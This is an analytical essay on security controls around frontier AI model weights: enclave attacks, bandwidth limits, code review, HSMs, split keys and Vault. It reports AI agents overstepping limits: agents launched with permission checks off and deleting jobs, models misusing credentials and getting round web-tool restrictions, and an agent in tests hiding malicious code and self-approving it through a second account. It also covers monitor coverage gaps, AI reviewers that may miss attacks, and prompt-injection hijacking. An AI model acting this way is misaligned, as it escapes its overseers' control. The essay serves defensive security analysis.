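Researchers have shown that the physical gap can be exploited in practice. In 2025, separate groups published WireTap and Battering RAM, attacks that use a small device attached to a server's memory to extract secrets from enclaves. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue then extended WireTap to newer machines. Their attack, TEE.fail, affects the current confidential computing products of both Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reported that it also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation because the GPU relies on the main processor, the same dependence that worries Thiergart and colleagues.

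*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) described TEE.fail as cheap and simple, but noted that the attacker must also have compromised the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part. The attack therefore takes at least two people if a provider keeps its technicians out of its software and its software engineers out of its buildings, but an employee with both kinds of access could carry it out alone.

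*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents another inexpensive device that someone can install in minutes. The device makes a server keep using old data as if it were new. On Intel's machines, the researchers could use this to forge attestations. That completely undermines step 5, because the key service would send the key to a machine that only appears to be safe.

Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that physical access is outside their products' threat models. That is a fair answer for a customer worried about remote hackers, but less helpful to one who bought confidential computing to avoid having to trust the provider. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reasonably points out that tightly guarded data centers resist these attacks better, but the guards work for the provider, and in Habryka's scenario an executive could order them to let an attacker in.

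Some attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes one in which a malicious hypervisor can read and change the memory of protected AMD machines, and *SKYFALL* describes another in which privileged software recovers data from them. The host's administrators, whom confidential computing is supposed to exclude, could carry out such attacks. A manufacturer can often fix these flaws with an update, whereas *TEE Anchor* concludes that fixing the weakness behind TEE.fail and Battering RAM requires a change to the processor's hardware. Until the provider installs the update, however, the host's administrators are again among the people who must be trusted.

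An attestation identifies the software on a machine, but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a particular connection, and that none stopped an attacker from redirecting the connection to a compromised machine. A developer that relies on a provider's guards needs to know that its weights are going to the guarded building, and attestation alone may not establish that.

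One response is to control the building as well. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data centers with fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access. RAND thinks organizations could build them now with proven technology, but recommends them only for uses such as national security and emergency response, because most customers would find the restrictions too severe.

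### Limits on outbound bandwidth

A limit on how fast data can leave a server still works against someone with root privileges on it, if a separate device on the network enforces the limit. That person can read the weights but can't send them out any faster. The limit protects the weights because they are much larger than the text the model produces, so a rate fast enough for the text can still make copying the weights slow.

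In 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new controls. To set them up, the company had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it detect intruders. It expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had compromised much else would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed.

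Thiergart and colleagues would put the limit in hardware, at the boundary of each Weight Enclave, their term for an isolated network that holds the most sensitive models. A Weight Enclave is much larger than the enclave inside a processor. They treat the limit as the last defense, one that should hold even if monitoring fails and nobody notices the theft.

Suppose a site holds a two-terabyte model and can send out at most 200 kilobytes per second, enough for about 50,000 short pieces of text each second. Copying the model out would take about 116 days, even if the thief used the entire connection and left none for customers. But if the company keeps copies at ten sites, each with the same limit, a thief with access to all of them could take a tenth from each and finish in under 12 days. A developer should therefore consider the total number of copies when setting its limits.

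A low bandwidth limit also hinders legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's reasoning text before sending out its answers, and by moving systems that need a lot of data inside the boundary. They concede that training one model across several sites may become infeasible. Their approach also assumes that the model is much larger than its necessary output, so it would protect a small model poorly.

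Who can raise the limit depends on where it is enforced. If it is a setting on the server, anyone with root privileges there can remove it. If it is a rule in the provider's network, the developer's network administrators, the holder of the cloud root account and some of the provider's engineers can change it. If a hardware device enforces it, anyone who can reconfigure the device, replace it or run a second cable around it can remove or bypass the limit. In a rented building, that may again be the provider's staff.

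The SL5 draft lets the developer choose the bandwidth limit. At least one custodian with the highest clearance must take part in operations on the weights, but raising the limit might not count as such an operation unless the developer says so. The draft also deliberately lets staff move larger amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, which bypass the limit because they pass through no network device. The people who approve those shipments, and whoever holds the drives' keys, therefore have as much power over what leaves as the person who sets the limit.

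## Who can change the code and settings that enforce the rules

Bandwidth limits and approval rules mostly exist as code and settings, which engineers change every day. At the example developer, any two engineers together can change the approval software, and three engineers can each change it alone in an emergency. Whether an ordinary change really takes two people depends on every step between an engineer's edit and the program that runs on the servers.

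### From an edit to a running program

Suppose an engineer wants the approval software to let an automated backup account read the weights without a colleague's approval. The engineer edits a copy of the code, which doesn't affect the servers yet. The engineer then saves the edit as a commit, a record of which lines changed, and signs it. After a colleague reads and approves the change, it joins the shared code in the company's repository. A build system turns the code into a program, and a deployment system installs it on the servers.

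The details vary between companies, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Step | Who approves | Who may be able to skip it | Who controls the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed commit | The author, by signing | A repository administrator who turns off the signature requirement | Whoever registers employees' signing keys |
| Review | A colleague who owns that part of the code | A repository administrator who can add code without review | Whoever can edit the list of owners |
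| Build | Nobody, because it runs automatically | An engineer who can install a program built elsewhere | The build system's administrators |
| Deployment | The engineers who run the service | Anyone with emergency permission | Whoever can edit the deployment policy |

The list of code owners is often a file in the same repository as the code. If the file names owners for itself, changing it requires their approval. Otherwise, an engineer might be able to add a friend to the list through an ordinary review, then ask the friend to approve a change to the code that enforces the rules.

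The reviewer also has to approve the final version of the code, or the author could add unreviewed lines after the approval. A repository can cancel approvals automatically whenever the code changes, but an administrator can turn off this setting too.

Reviewers read source code, but the servers run the program built from it, so an engineer who can install a program from a laptop can bypass review. (Even an untampered build relies on the compiler, which Thompson showed can insert code that no reviewer sees.) The best place for a check is therefore the last step, installation, because a check there can refuse any program that skipped the earlier steps.

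### Google's deployment check

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes such a check. Borg is the system that runs Google's software across its data centers. Google wants to stop an employee acting alone from accessing user data, directly or indirectly, without proper authorization and justification.

Most of Google's code is in one central repository, and at least one engineer other than the author must approve each change. An isolated build system, which the employees using it cannot alter, then produces the program and a signed certificate. The certificate lists the source code, the build settings and a fingerprint of the program, so a program that is changed later no longer matches its certificate.

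Every service at Google has its own identity, which determines what data it can read. When an engineer tries to start a program under that identity, Borg's central controller checks the program against the service's policy. By default, the policy requires that Google can trace the program to readable source code, that the code comes from the proper place in the repository, and that any settings supplied at the start went through the same review as the code. The controller issues the credentials that the program needs to prove its identity to other services only after the program passes this check. The check applies even to engineers with permission to run the service.

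An AI developer could protect its weights by giving the credentials needed to access them only to reviewed programs. An engineer could still write an unreviewed program, but it wouldn't get those credentials.

Changing a service's policy is a code change that needs review, so one engineer cannot loosen it alone. Services that don't handle sensitive data can have a looser policy. In rare circumstances, an approved exception can also loosen a service's policy or even turn the check off entirely. Some services can opt out of blocking at deployment with adequate justification. Google doesn't say who grants these exceptions or how many people must agree. It says only that it tightly controls the systems that enforce the check, with automated requirements and "additional manual controls". Outsiders therefore can't work out how few people could turn off the check itself.

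In an emergency, a developer can use a special flag to override the check and run unreviewed code. The developer must give a justification, which the system logs with a snapshot of the code. The system also notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. At least once a day, a separate process looks for running programs that break their current policy, including those started in an emergency, and alerts the service's owners.

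Google mentions no second approver for the override, so one person may be able to use it alone. It also doesn't say that anyone must review each use afterwards, although the notifications make a review possible. Such an override may be a good compromise for restoring a broken email service, but it is less suitable for model weights, because someone could copy them before the security team reads the notification. An AI developer could let the override restart a service without giving the unreviewed program access to the weights.

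The check also fits research poorly. Google says that human review before deployment does not suit the iterative development of machine learning code, and that it uses other controls there, which it doesn't describe. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, says that reviewed code in the company's shared repositories covered the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. Researchers often need to work closely with models, so the least-reviewed code may run near the most valuable files.

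### Two unauthorized changes to Grok

A company can have a review process that its software doesn't enforce. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. The next day, xAI said an unauthorized modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*.

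Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." It was the second such incident in about three months. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized modification of the system prompt in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

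xAI promised additional checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and it posted Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* notes that the company disclosed neither who made the change nor how. It also didn't say what happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

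The right fix depends on how the employee made the change. The employee may have edited the live prompt directly, used an administrator's power to skip review, or followed an emergency procedure. A check like Google's, which treats settings like code, would stop a direct edit but not someone entitled to override the check.

Publishing the prompt helps outsiders find strange instructions only if Grok is using the published version. Someone who can bypass review of the live prompt could change it and leave the public copy as it was. Users noticed the May change the same day because Grok's answers were so odd, but a subtler change could have lasted much longer.

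### What would have found the classifier gap

For eleven months, an internal-use setting disabled Anthropic's blocking classifiers and their logs on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought someone seeking a biological weapon could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

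Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report. In August, the company raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

An ordinary code review could easily have missed the mistake, which was to apply a setting with a legitimate internal purpose to people outside the company. A reviewer of the feedback platform's code might have seen only a familiar setting, and would have needed to know what it did in another part of the system to notice the error. Google's daily check might have missed it too, because it looks for programs that break their policy, and a setting that had passed review could comply with that policy.

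An alarm for a suspicious lack of flags might have helped. Watching the log of flagged traffic couldn't have, because the setting kept it empty. The 1,197 transcripts later rated as high risk average between three and four a day. The blocking classifiers would have flagged a different number, but many of these transcripts came from people testing the safeguards. If testers try to trigger the classifiers every week and never succeed, the classifiers probably aren't working.

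The most reliable check would be to send a harmless test message, designed to trigger the classifiers, through every route to a model each day. If the model answers, the block isn't working, regardless of the settings. Anthropic already uses this kind of test elsewhere. Its February sabotage report describes automatic tests that infrastructure code hasn't broken a security rule, for example by checking that two machines that shouldn't be able to exchange traffic can't.

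Both the alarm and the test message require a complete list of the ways people reach the models. A team that forgot the feedback platforms when it assessed risk could also leave them off this list, so it would be safer to compile it from records of which accounts use the models. Anthropic could also have limited the damage by giving blocking and logging separate settings, with different people in charge of each. The classifiers still would not have blocked anything, but if they had kept running, their flags would have accumulated where someone could see them.

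### Whose authority an agent carries

An AI model that can change the access-control system's software is also one of its administrators, and AI systems now do much of this work. Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production repositories, according to The Next Web. In February, Anthropic reported that it was using Claude Opus 4.6 widely in research, training, security and deployment safeguards, both with and without human operators.

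An AI agent can act through an employee's account or have its own. If it uses the employee's account, the access policy treats its actions as the employee's, and the log may not show which of them acted. A separate account makes the log clearer, but anyone who can give the agent instructions may be able to use its permissions. Google lets only the employees responsible for a service run programs under that service's identity, and a developer could apply the same rule to its agents.

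When an agent uses an employee's authority, the employee is supposed to supervise it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually asks its user to approve any command that isn't on an allowed list. But Anthropic found that this review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because almost every command is harmless, so users stop being careful. A majority of users also let the agent use their permissions to make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

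Agents can also pass permissions on to other agents. In the incident where an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of jobs, outdated instructions had caused the main agent to launch others with their permission checks off. Anthropic discovered the problem through the deletions, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. On August 31, Anthropic said it was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which is a separate problem from employees doing so deliberately.

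An agent may also use permissions in ways nobody intended. On very rare occasions, Opus 4.6 tried to force changes into the main version of a repository or used credentials for purposes its user had not intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its web tool with link-shortening services. The company judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than its models' earlier intrusions into outside systems. They are still a reason to be careful about giving an agent administrative access, because an agent that treats a restriction as an obstacle to its task could change the restriction if it had permission.

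Someone outside the company might try to hijack an agent by planting instructions in text that it reads. Anthropic considered this risk for agents that are exempt from its biological classifiers and have broad internet access, and judged it extremely unlikely that an attacker could get serious help with a weapon this way. It argued that if such hijacking worked reliably, criminals would already be using it on a large scale to get free computing, and none are known to have succeeded. This is decent evidence that hijacking doesn't work routinely, but it doesn't rule out a single success, which is all an attacker would need to change an access rule.

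Monitoring covers some of these agents much better than others. As of August, one of Anthropic's monitors checked 25% of potentially consequential actions by the company's most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that appeared to use tools. The cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in that other traffic. A second monitor, which sees only the model's output, checked 5% of outputs that included extended reasoning and signs of tool use. An agent that administers accounts through uncommon software might therefore get less scrutiny than one that fixes bugs.

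### Whether an AI reviewer can be the second party

In February 2026, people at Anthropic reviewed code before it entered shared repositories. A Claude model also looked for common errors, obvious security flaws and differences between what a change was supposed to do and what it did. By August the model reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) inferred from the company's description that humans no longer do most internal code reviews, which is plausible given how much code Claude writes.

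Anthropic's two-party control over the weights requires "a second employee", so a model presumably can't approve a request. But if a model could approve changes to the approval software, an engineer might need only that model's approval to remove that requirement.

Whether an AI reviewer makes such a change harder depends first on who controls the reviewer. If the author of a change can edit the reviewer's instructions, choose which model does the review or override its decision, the author can still make the change alone. If changing or overriding the reviewer takes two other people, the author has to involve them or get the model to approve the change.

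Getting a harmful change past an AI reviewer may not be very hard. Anthropic tested a related system, the AI supervisor that monitors its coding agents, and it caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks. It also caught all 37 examples in a second set, 98% of 46 in a third, and all five edited real cases. If a code reviewer missed 9% of harmful changes and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would have about a 61% chance of getting at least one through. A human colleague who had rejected nine suspicious changes would surely tell someone, but an AI reviewer offers similar protection only if its rejections go to a person other than the change's author.

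Review is less reliable when the same model writes and reviews a change. If two reviewers each miss 9% of harmful changes and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.81%. Two copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things, and in the worst case they would still miss 9%. If the model is hiding a harmful goal, the reviewer may share it and deliberately approve a harmful change. Someone who had secretly tampered with the model's training could influence both the author and the reviewer.

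A different model would make shared mistakes less likely, especially if another company trained it, but the developer might not want to show its security code to a competitor's model. In February, Anthropic used Opus 4.5 to review code while its most used model was Opus 4.6, but it emphasized how similar the two models were. Anthropic trusted the Claude models that score its safety tests mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their outputs.

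According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project. It then used another account it controlled to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. A rule that counts accounts would treat these accounts as two parties. Approval software that accepts agents therefore needs a record of which accounts belong to the same agent, which agents run on the same model and who started them.

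If one agent can write a change, another can approve it, and the deployment system then installs it automatically, no person needs to be involved. A developer should count the people a change needs separately from the models, and require at least one person for any change to the access policy or the software that enforces it. That person also has to read the change properly, which may be difficult when models write code faster than people can review it.

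AI reviewers can still be useful critics. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to review part of the August risk report. Mythos 5 wrote its review in 24 minutes. It began by disclosing its conflict of interest as a Claude model, and it called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". The Next Web reports that Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair but published the report without addressing the first two in more detail, which it said would have been worthwhile given more time. Mythos 5 could criticize the report but couldn't block it, so its review was not two-party control, which requires a second party who can refuse.

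Anthropic argued in February that Opus 4.6 would struggle to hide a backdoor, a secret way into the company's systems, because the model was not good at subtle deception and security-relevant code got more consistent review than early research. It said it would need to revisit the argument if a model of roughly similar ability inserted a lasting backdoor undetected. It also acknowledged that it had not tested its automatic monitors end to end.

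Outside reviewers have checked parts of this case. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) used an unredacted copy of the report and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly, though further analysis would have improved it in places. According to thezvi, the METR staff member who tested Anthropic's monitoring by attacking it found no new weakness as severe as those the company already knew about. This is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic might not have fixed those known weaknesses.

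METR's review of the August report was more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions during the publication process. Reviewers can find weak arguments by reading a report, but to confirm who can change the approval software, they would need to inspect the repository's permissions, the deployment policy and the accounts that agents use.

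## Hardware security modules and split keys

Code review limits who can change the software that guards a key, but an engineer with root privileges on a server can read any key stored there. A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate, tamper-resistant device that prevents this by keeping the key inside it. If the only key that decrypts a model's weights is in an HSM, someone who copies the encrypted file cannot read the weights unless the HSM decrypts them.

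### What an HSM does and does not do

A program sends data to the HSM and gets back a result, such as a signature or decrypted data. The key leaves the device only in encrypted form, when somebody backs it up. An intruder who takes over the server can therefore use the key during the intrusion but can't keep a copy.

An HSM performs any operation its settings allow for anyone with the right login, whatever their purpose. If the approval software has that login, whoever controls the software can use the HSM to decrypt whatever they choose, and the HSM's log will show ordinary requests from the usual program.

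Entrust's *Managing card sets and softcards* describes a level of protection at which keys are "usable at any time without further authorization". The *nShield Security World v13.9.0 Management Guide* (2025) warns that Entrust's system relies on the customer's operating system to control access. An engineer with root privileges can switch those controls off.

### Officers and users

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for devices and programs that handle cryptographic keys. It has four security levels and, according to NIST, covers areas including roles and authentication. A checklist kept by Mozilla, apparently for the previous version of the standard, lists two required roles, a user who performs cryptographic operations and a crypto officer who initializes and manages the device.

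The current version requires less separation of roles. Corsec's *FIPS 140-3* lists crypto officer, user and maintenance roles, but only the crypto officer role is mandatory. UpGuard's *What is FIPS 140-3?* also describes the user role as now optional. A certified device could therefore let a single role manage and use the keys. Even if the device has separate roles, the company that buys it can give one employee the logins for both.

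Thales, a large HSM manufacturer, divides these powers more finely on its Luna HSMs, according to its *Best Practices*. The HSM security officer sets rules for the whole device, updates its software, and creates or deletes partitions, which are separate compartments for keys. Each partition also has its own security officer. Neither security officer can see or use the keys. A Crypto Officer creates, uses, backs up and deletes them, and an optional Crypto User can only use them. Confusingly, Thales' Crypto Officer is the main user of the keys, not the device's administrator. An auditor manages the logs and has no other access.

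By default, a Crypto Officer or Crypto User can use a key alone and a security officer cannot. But Thales tells customers who don't need this separation to let one person control the logins for every role. A company can also turn on a setting that lets a partition's security officer reset the Crypto Officer's login after too many failed attempts. The security officer could then choose the new login and use the keys, much as an identity administrator can take over a colleague's account. With the setting off, as it is by default, a company whose Crypto Officer is locked out has to restore its keys from a backup.

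Keys in an HSM are easier to destroy than to steal. The device erases everything on it after three failed logins in a row as security officer, and customers can't change that limit. This stops people from guessing the login, but someone without a valid login might be able to destroy the keys.

### Cards and quorums

An HSM can also require several people to log in to a role together. In Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication*, the device splits the role's login secret among up to 16 physical keys (*n*) and requires a minimum number of them (*k*) to log in. Other HSMs use smart cards, as do the custodians of the DNS root's keys. Thales generally recommends a quorum and gives 2 of 3 as an example. It advises against making *k* equal to *n*, because one absent holder would then block everyone. Customers can require a quorum for all roles, some or none. Models that use passwords don't offer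 quorums.

The quorum controls who can log in, but not who can use the key afterwards. Thales lets a company "activate" a partition, so that once the quorum has logged in, an application can use the keys with an ordinary password until the device loses power. Another setting keeps the partition active through outages of up to two hours. Three custodians might therefore meet in January and not be needed again until the summer. In the meantime, one person who controls the application can use the key alone.

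Entrust's operator cards, which protect keys in everyday use, have a similar limitation. The default quorum is one card, and some applications can't ask for more, so they work only with a quorum of one. Entrust uses a separate set of administrator cards for recovery and configuration, and different actions can require different numbers of them. A developer that reports "3 of 5" should say which actions that covers, because an attacker will choose the action that needs the fewest cards.

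Thales recommends duplicating every credential, including complete sets of split ones, and keeping copies in secure off-site storage. If one safe contains a full duplicate set, anyone who can open it alone has a quorum, unless the holders have protected their keys with PINs. Thales recommends requiring at least two people to open such a safe. Having no spares is also risky, because if Entrust's administrator cards become unusable, the customer has to replace the entire setup and generate new keys.

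### Backup, firmware updates and factory reset

Backing up a Luna HSM requires the Crypto Officer's login and a "cloning domain", a secret that determines which other HSMs may receive the keys. Someone with both, and a compatible HSM of their own, could make a working copy of the keys outside the company's control. Each secret can have its own quorum, so a company that requires three people for the Crypto Officer login should also require three for the domain. Thales notes that customers often set the domain once and forget about it for years, and that the only way to check it is to attempt a copy or backup.

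An HSM's firmware enforces its rules, so anyone who can replace the firmware might be able to change all the rules. The procedure in Thales' *Updating the Luna HSM Firmware* requires two logins, one for the appliance that contains the HSM and one for the HSM security officer. One person with both logins can install an update alone. A package that the customer downloads separately also needs an authentication code from Thales, which should make it hard for the customer's administrators to install firmware they wrote themselves. The customer then also has to trust the people at Thales who can produce a package the HSM will accept.

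The security officer can return to the previous firmware, but according to Thales' *Rolling Back the Luna HSM Firmware* this erases every key. An administrator therefore can't extract the device's keys by reinstalling an old version with a known flaw.

A factory reset also erases the keys. According to Thales' *Resetting the Luna Network HSM to Factory Condition*, written for version 7.7.0, only the HSM security officer can perform the reset. The current instructions, Thales' *Resetting the Luna Network HSM 7 to Factory Condition*, require a serial console, which usually means a direct cable connection, but include no security officer login. On a Keyfactor appliance, the reset is always available from a front-panel menu, after a few confirmation questions. One person with physical access may therefore be able to destroy the keys, though not to steal them.

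### Shamir's scheme

Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* describes a way to split a key among several people so that any *k* of them can recover it, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. This is safer than giving each of two people half the key's digits, because each holder would then have only half the digits left to guess, and losing either half would lose the key.

For *k* = 2, the method works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The dealer, the person or program that creates the shares, picks a random slope, here 5, and calculates points on the line f(x) = 7 + 5x. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing each result by 17 and keeping the remainder.

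| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 12 |
| x = 2 | 7 + 10 = 17 | 0 |
| x = 3 | 7 + 15 = 22 | 5 |

The first and third holders can recover the secret as follows:

1. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the value changes by 5 − 12 = −7, which is the same as 10 modulo 17.
2. This change covers two steps, so twice the slope is 10 and the slope is 5.
3. The secret is the value at x = 0, one step back from the first share, so it is 12 − 5 = 7.

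The first holder knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 12. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 12. If the secret were 16, the slope would be 13, because they add up to 29, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the share contains no information about the secret. Real systems use the same arithmetic with much larger prime numbers. For a quorum of three, the dealer replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and higher quorums use more complicated curves.

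The basic scheme can't detect a false share. If the third holder submits 6 instead of 5, the calculation gives 15 instead of 7. An error of 1 in that share always shifts the answer by 8, so a dishonest third holder who sees the 15 can subtract 8 and learn the secret, while the first holder has only the wrong number.

People who leave the company can also keep their shares. The dealer can choose a new slope and issue new shares of the same secret, but any two of the old shares will still reveal it. To prevent this, the company has to change the secret itself, and even then a backup encrypted under the old secret remains exposed.

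### Signing without rebuilding the key

To use a split key, the holders normally enter their shares into one machine, which combines them into the whole key. Whoever controls that machine can copy the key and use it without the holders from then on. The dealer, who had the whole key before splitting it, can do the same.

Threshold signing avoids reassembling the key. In 2024, the Internet Research Task Force published one such method, FROST, as RFC 9591. In the first of its two rounds, each participating holder chooses secret random numbers and sends out matching public values. In the second, each holder uses their share, their random numbers and the message to calculate part of a signature. A coordinator adds up the parts, and anyone can check the result with a single public key, as they would an ordinary signature.

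Shamir's example shows why the holders don't need to reveal their shares. For the first and third holders, the secret is always 10 times the first share plus 8 times the third, modulo 17. Here, 10 × 12 + 8 × 5 = 160, which leaves a remainder of 7, the secret. The signature requires the secret multiplied by a number derived from the message. If that number is 2, the first holder calculates 10 × 12 × 2 = 240, which leaves 2, and the third calculates 8 × 5 × 2 = 80, which leaves 12. The parts add up to 14, which is twice the secret. In the full method, each holder also adds random numbers to their part so that nobody can work out the share from it.

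Unless the holders also create their shares jointly, the whole key exists at some point. RFC 9591 describes a setup in which a trusted dealer sees the whole key, and leaves joint creation to other methods.

Threshold signing prevents any single machine from leaking the key, but *k* holders can still sign the wrong thing. If they approve a new list of people allowed to access the weights without reading it, their signature is valid even if the list is bad. Each holder should therefore check the message on a device that the requester doesn't control. An administrator who can update the software on all those devices might still be able to produce a signature alone, as might a thief who takes over *k* of them.

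FROST is also limited to signing. Related methods can decrypt data with a split key, but the machine that requested it still ends up with the complete decrypted data.

### What Vault's quorum covers

Vault, a widely used program from HashiCorp, stores passwords and keys and gives them out according to stored policies. HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal* explains that an encryption key protects the data, a root key protects the encryption key, and an unseal key protects the root key. By default, Vault splits the unseal key into shares with Shamir's scheme. A newly started server is "sealed" and can do almost nothing until enough holders have entered their shares. It then stays unsealed until it restarts, its storage fails or someone seals it again.

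The same quorum can create a root token, a credential that can do anything in Vault. HashiCorp's *Tokens* recommends using root tokens only for initial setup or emergencies, with several people watching the screen, and revoking them immediately afterwards. Other powerful actions don't need a quorum:

| Action | Who has to take part |
|---|---|
| Unseal a server | A quorum of key holders |
| Create a root token without using an existing one | A quorum of key holders |
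| Create a root token with an existing one | One person who has a root token |
| Edit an access policy | One person whose token allows it |
| Seal a server | One operator with root privileges |

Policy edits are the most serious exception, because administrators make them every day. A HashiCorp support article explains how to give operators almost the same powers as a root token, and the only prerequisite it lists is a token that can write policies. If one administrator can edit the policies alone, that person can read a secret even when the company splits its unseal key among five people and requires three of them.

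The paid version of Vault can require additional approvals for selected requests. In one example from HashiCorp's *Use control groups for authorization*, a change needs two approvals from managers or team leads and one from a group called "superusers". An approval from a manager or team lead who is also a superuser counts toward both requirements, so two people can be enough. The rule is part of an access policy, and HashiCorp says that setting it up takes a highly privileged token, such as a root token, or permission to manage policies. Anyone who can edit the policy can presumably remove the rule, unless the company also requires approval for policy edits.

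Vault allows only one attempt at a time to create a root token or replace the key shares. Until 2026, anyone who could reach the server over the network could start or cancel an attempt, even without a key share. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-08* (2026) warned that an attacker could do this repeatedly and stop the real holders from completing a quorum. Since version 2.0, these operations have required a valid token as well as the shares.

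The fix makes it harder to recover from losing every valid token, because key holders can no longer create a root token with their shares alone. HashiCorp's *Important changes* describes a configuration setting that restores the old behavior, so whoever can edit the server's configuration can decide whether a quorum of key holders is enough to create a root token.

### Apple's destroyed cards

Apple has permanently given up one administrative power. It keeps recovery records for iCloud Keychain, its password storage service, so that customers who lose their devices can recover their passwords. Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* describes how groups of HSMs guard these records. To retrieve a record, the customer signs in, replies to a text message and enters a security code. Each HSM in the group independently checks that the customer hasn't made too many attempts, and a majority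 must agree before the group releases the record.

After several failures, the customer has to call Apple Support to get more attempts. After the tenth failure, the HSMs destroy the record. Without this limit, an Apple employee could try every code. The limit is in the HSMs' firmware, and Apple has destroyed the administrator cards that allowed anyone to change it. Any attempt to alter the firmware or reach the private key makes the HSMs delete the key.

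No group of Apple employees can now use those cards to raise the limit, no matter how many agree or who orders it. But Apple also can't use the cards to correct a mistake in the firmware. It would presumably have to set up new HSMs and move its customers to them. A customer who has forgotten the code loses the record permanently, and sabotage could destroy all the records protected by that group of HSMs.

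Apple can accept these drawbacks because the loss can usually be repaired. It notifies the affected customers, who can enroll again, and most of them probably still have their passwords on a device. An AI developer that lost the only key to its only copy of a model would have to train the model again. The developer could keep another copy under a different key, but the people who control that key could then release the weights without touching the locked device.

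Apple's customers still have to trust Apple after it destroys the cards. Outsiders have only Apple's word that it destroyed all of them, and Apple still writes the software on the devices where customers enter their codes.

### Why encrypting weights is not enough

A developer would normally encrypt the weights with a separate file key and have the HSM encrypt only that key, rather than pass terabytes of weights through the HSM. To load the model, a server sends the encrypted file key to the HSM, which decrypts it and sends it back. The HSM's own key never leaves the HSM, but the server now has the file key in memory and will soon have the decrypted weights there too.

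Suppose the example developer requires three of five custodians to approve each decryption. They approve one on Monday so that a team can test the model. On Tuesday, one of the six engineers with root privileges copies the weights from the server's memory. The custodians controlled when the weights left storage, but they had no control over what happened next, and changing the key on Wednesday wouldn't recover the copy. For a model in use, the smallest sufficient group is still one person. (Confidential computing can keep the weights encrypted in memory, with the limits already described.)

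A quorum is also impractical for a model that serves customers, because servers restart at all hours and three custodians can't approve each restart. The developer will want the HSM to release the file key automatically to any server that meets certain conditions, so whoever sets those conditions will have more control over the weights than the custodians do.

Split keys suit weights that nobody is using, such as those in backups, retired models and the encrypted drives that the SL5 draft lets staff carry between sites. Staff rarely need to open these files, so having to gather three people is not much trouble. An engineer who copies one of the files can't use the weights unless a decrypted copy exists somewhere else. The developer also has to protect the keys from destruction. If every copy of a model depends on one HSM key, the company could lose the model in a factory reset unless it has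 a working backup of the key.

### The developer's HSM or the provider's

A developer that buys its own HSM chooses the officers, the custodians and the people who can enter the room. It also has to test its backups and find enough reliable staff to fill these roles, with cover for illness and holidays. A small security team may give one person several logins, which would undo much of the protection that comes from dividing control among several people.

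If a cloud provider runs the HSM, its staff maintain the hardware, firmware and backups, and the developer writes the rules for using each key. This is easier and may well be more reliable. But the holder of the example developer's cloud root account could still change those rules without anyone else's approval, even for an archived model's key.

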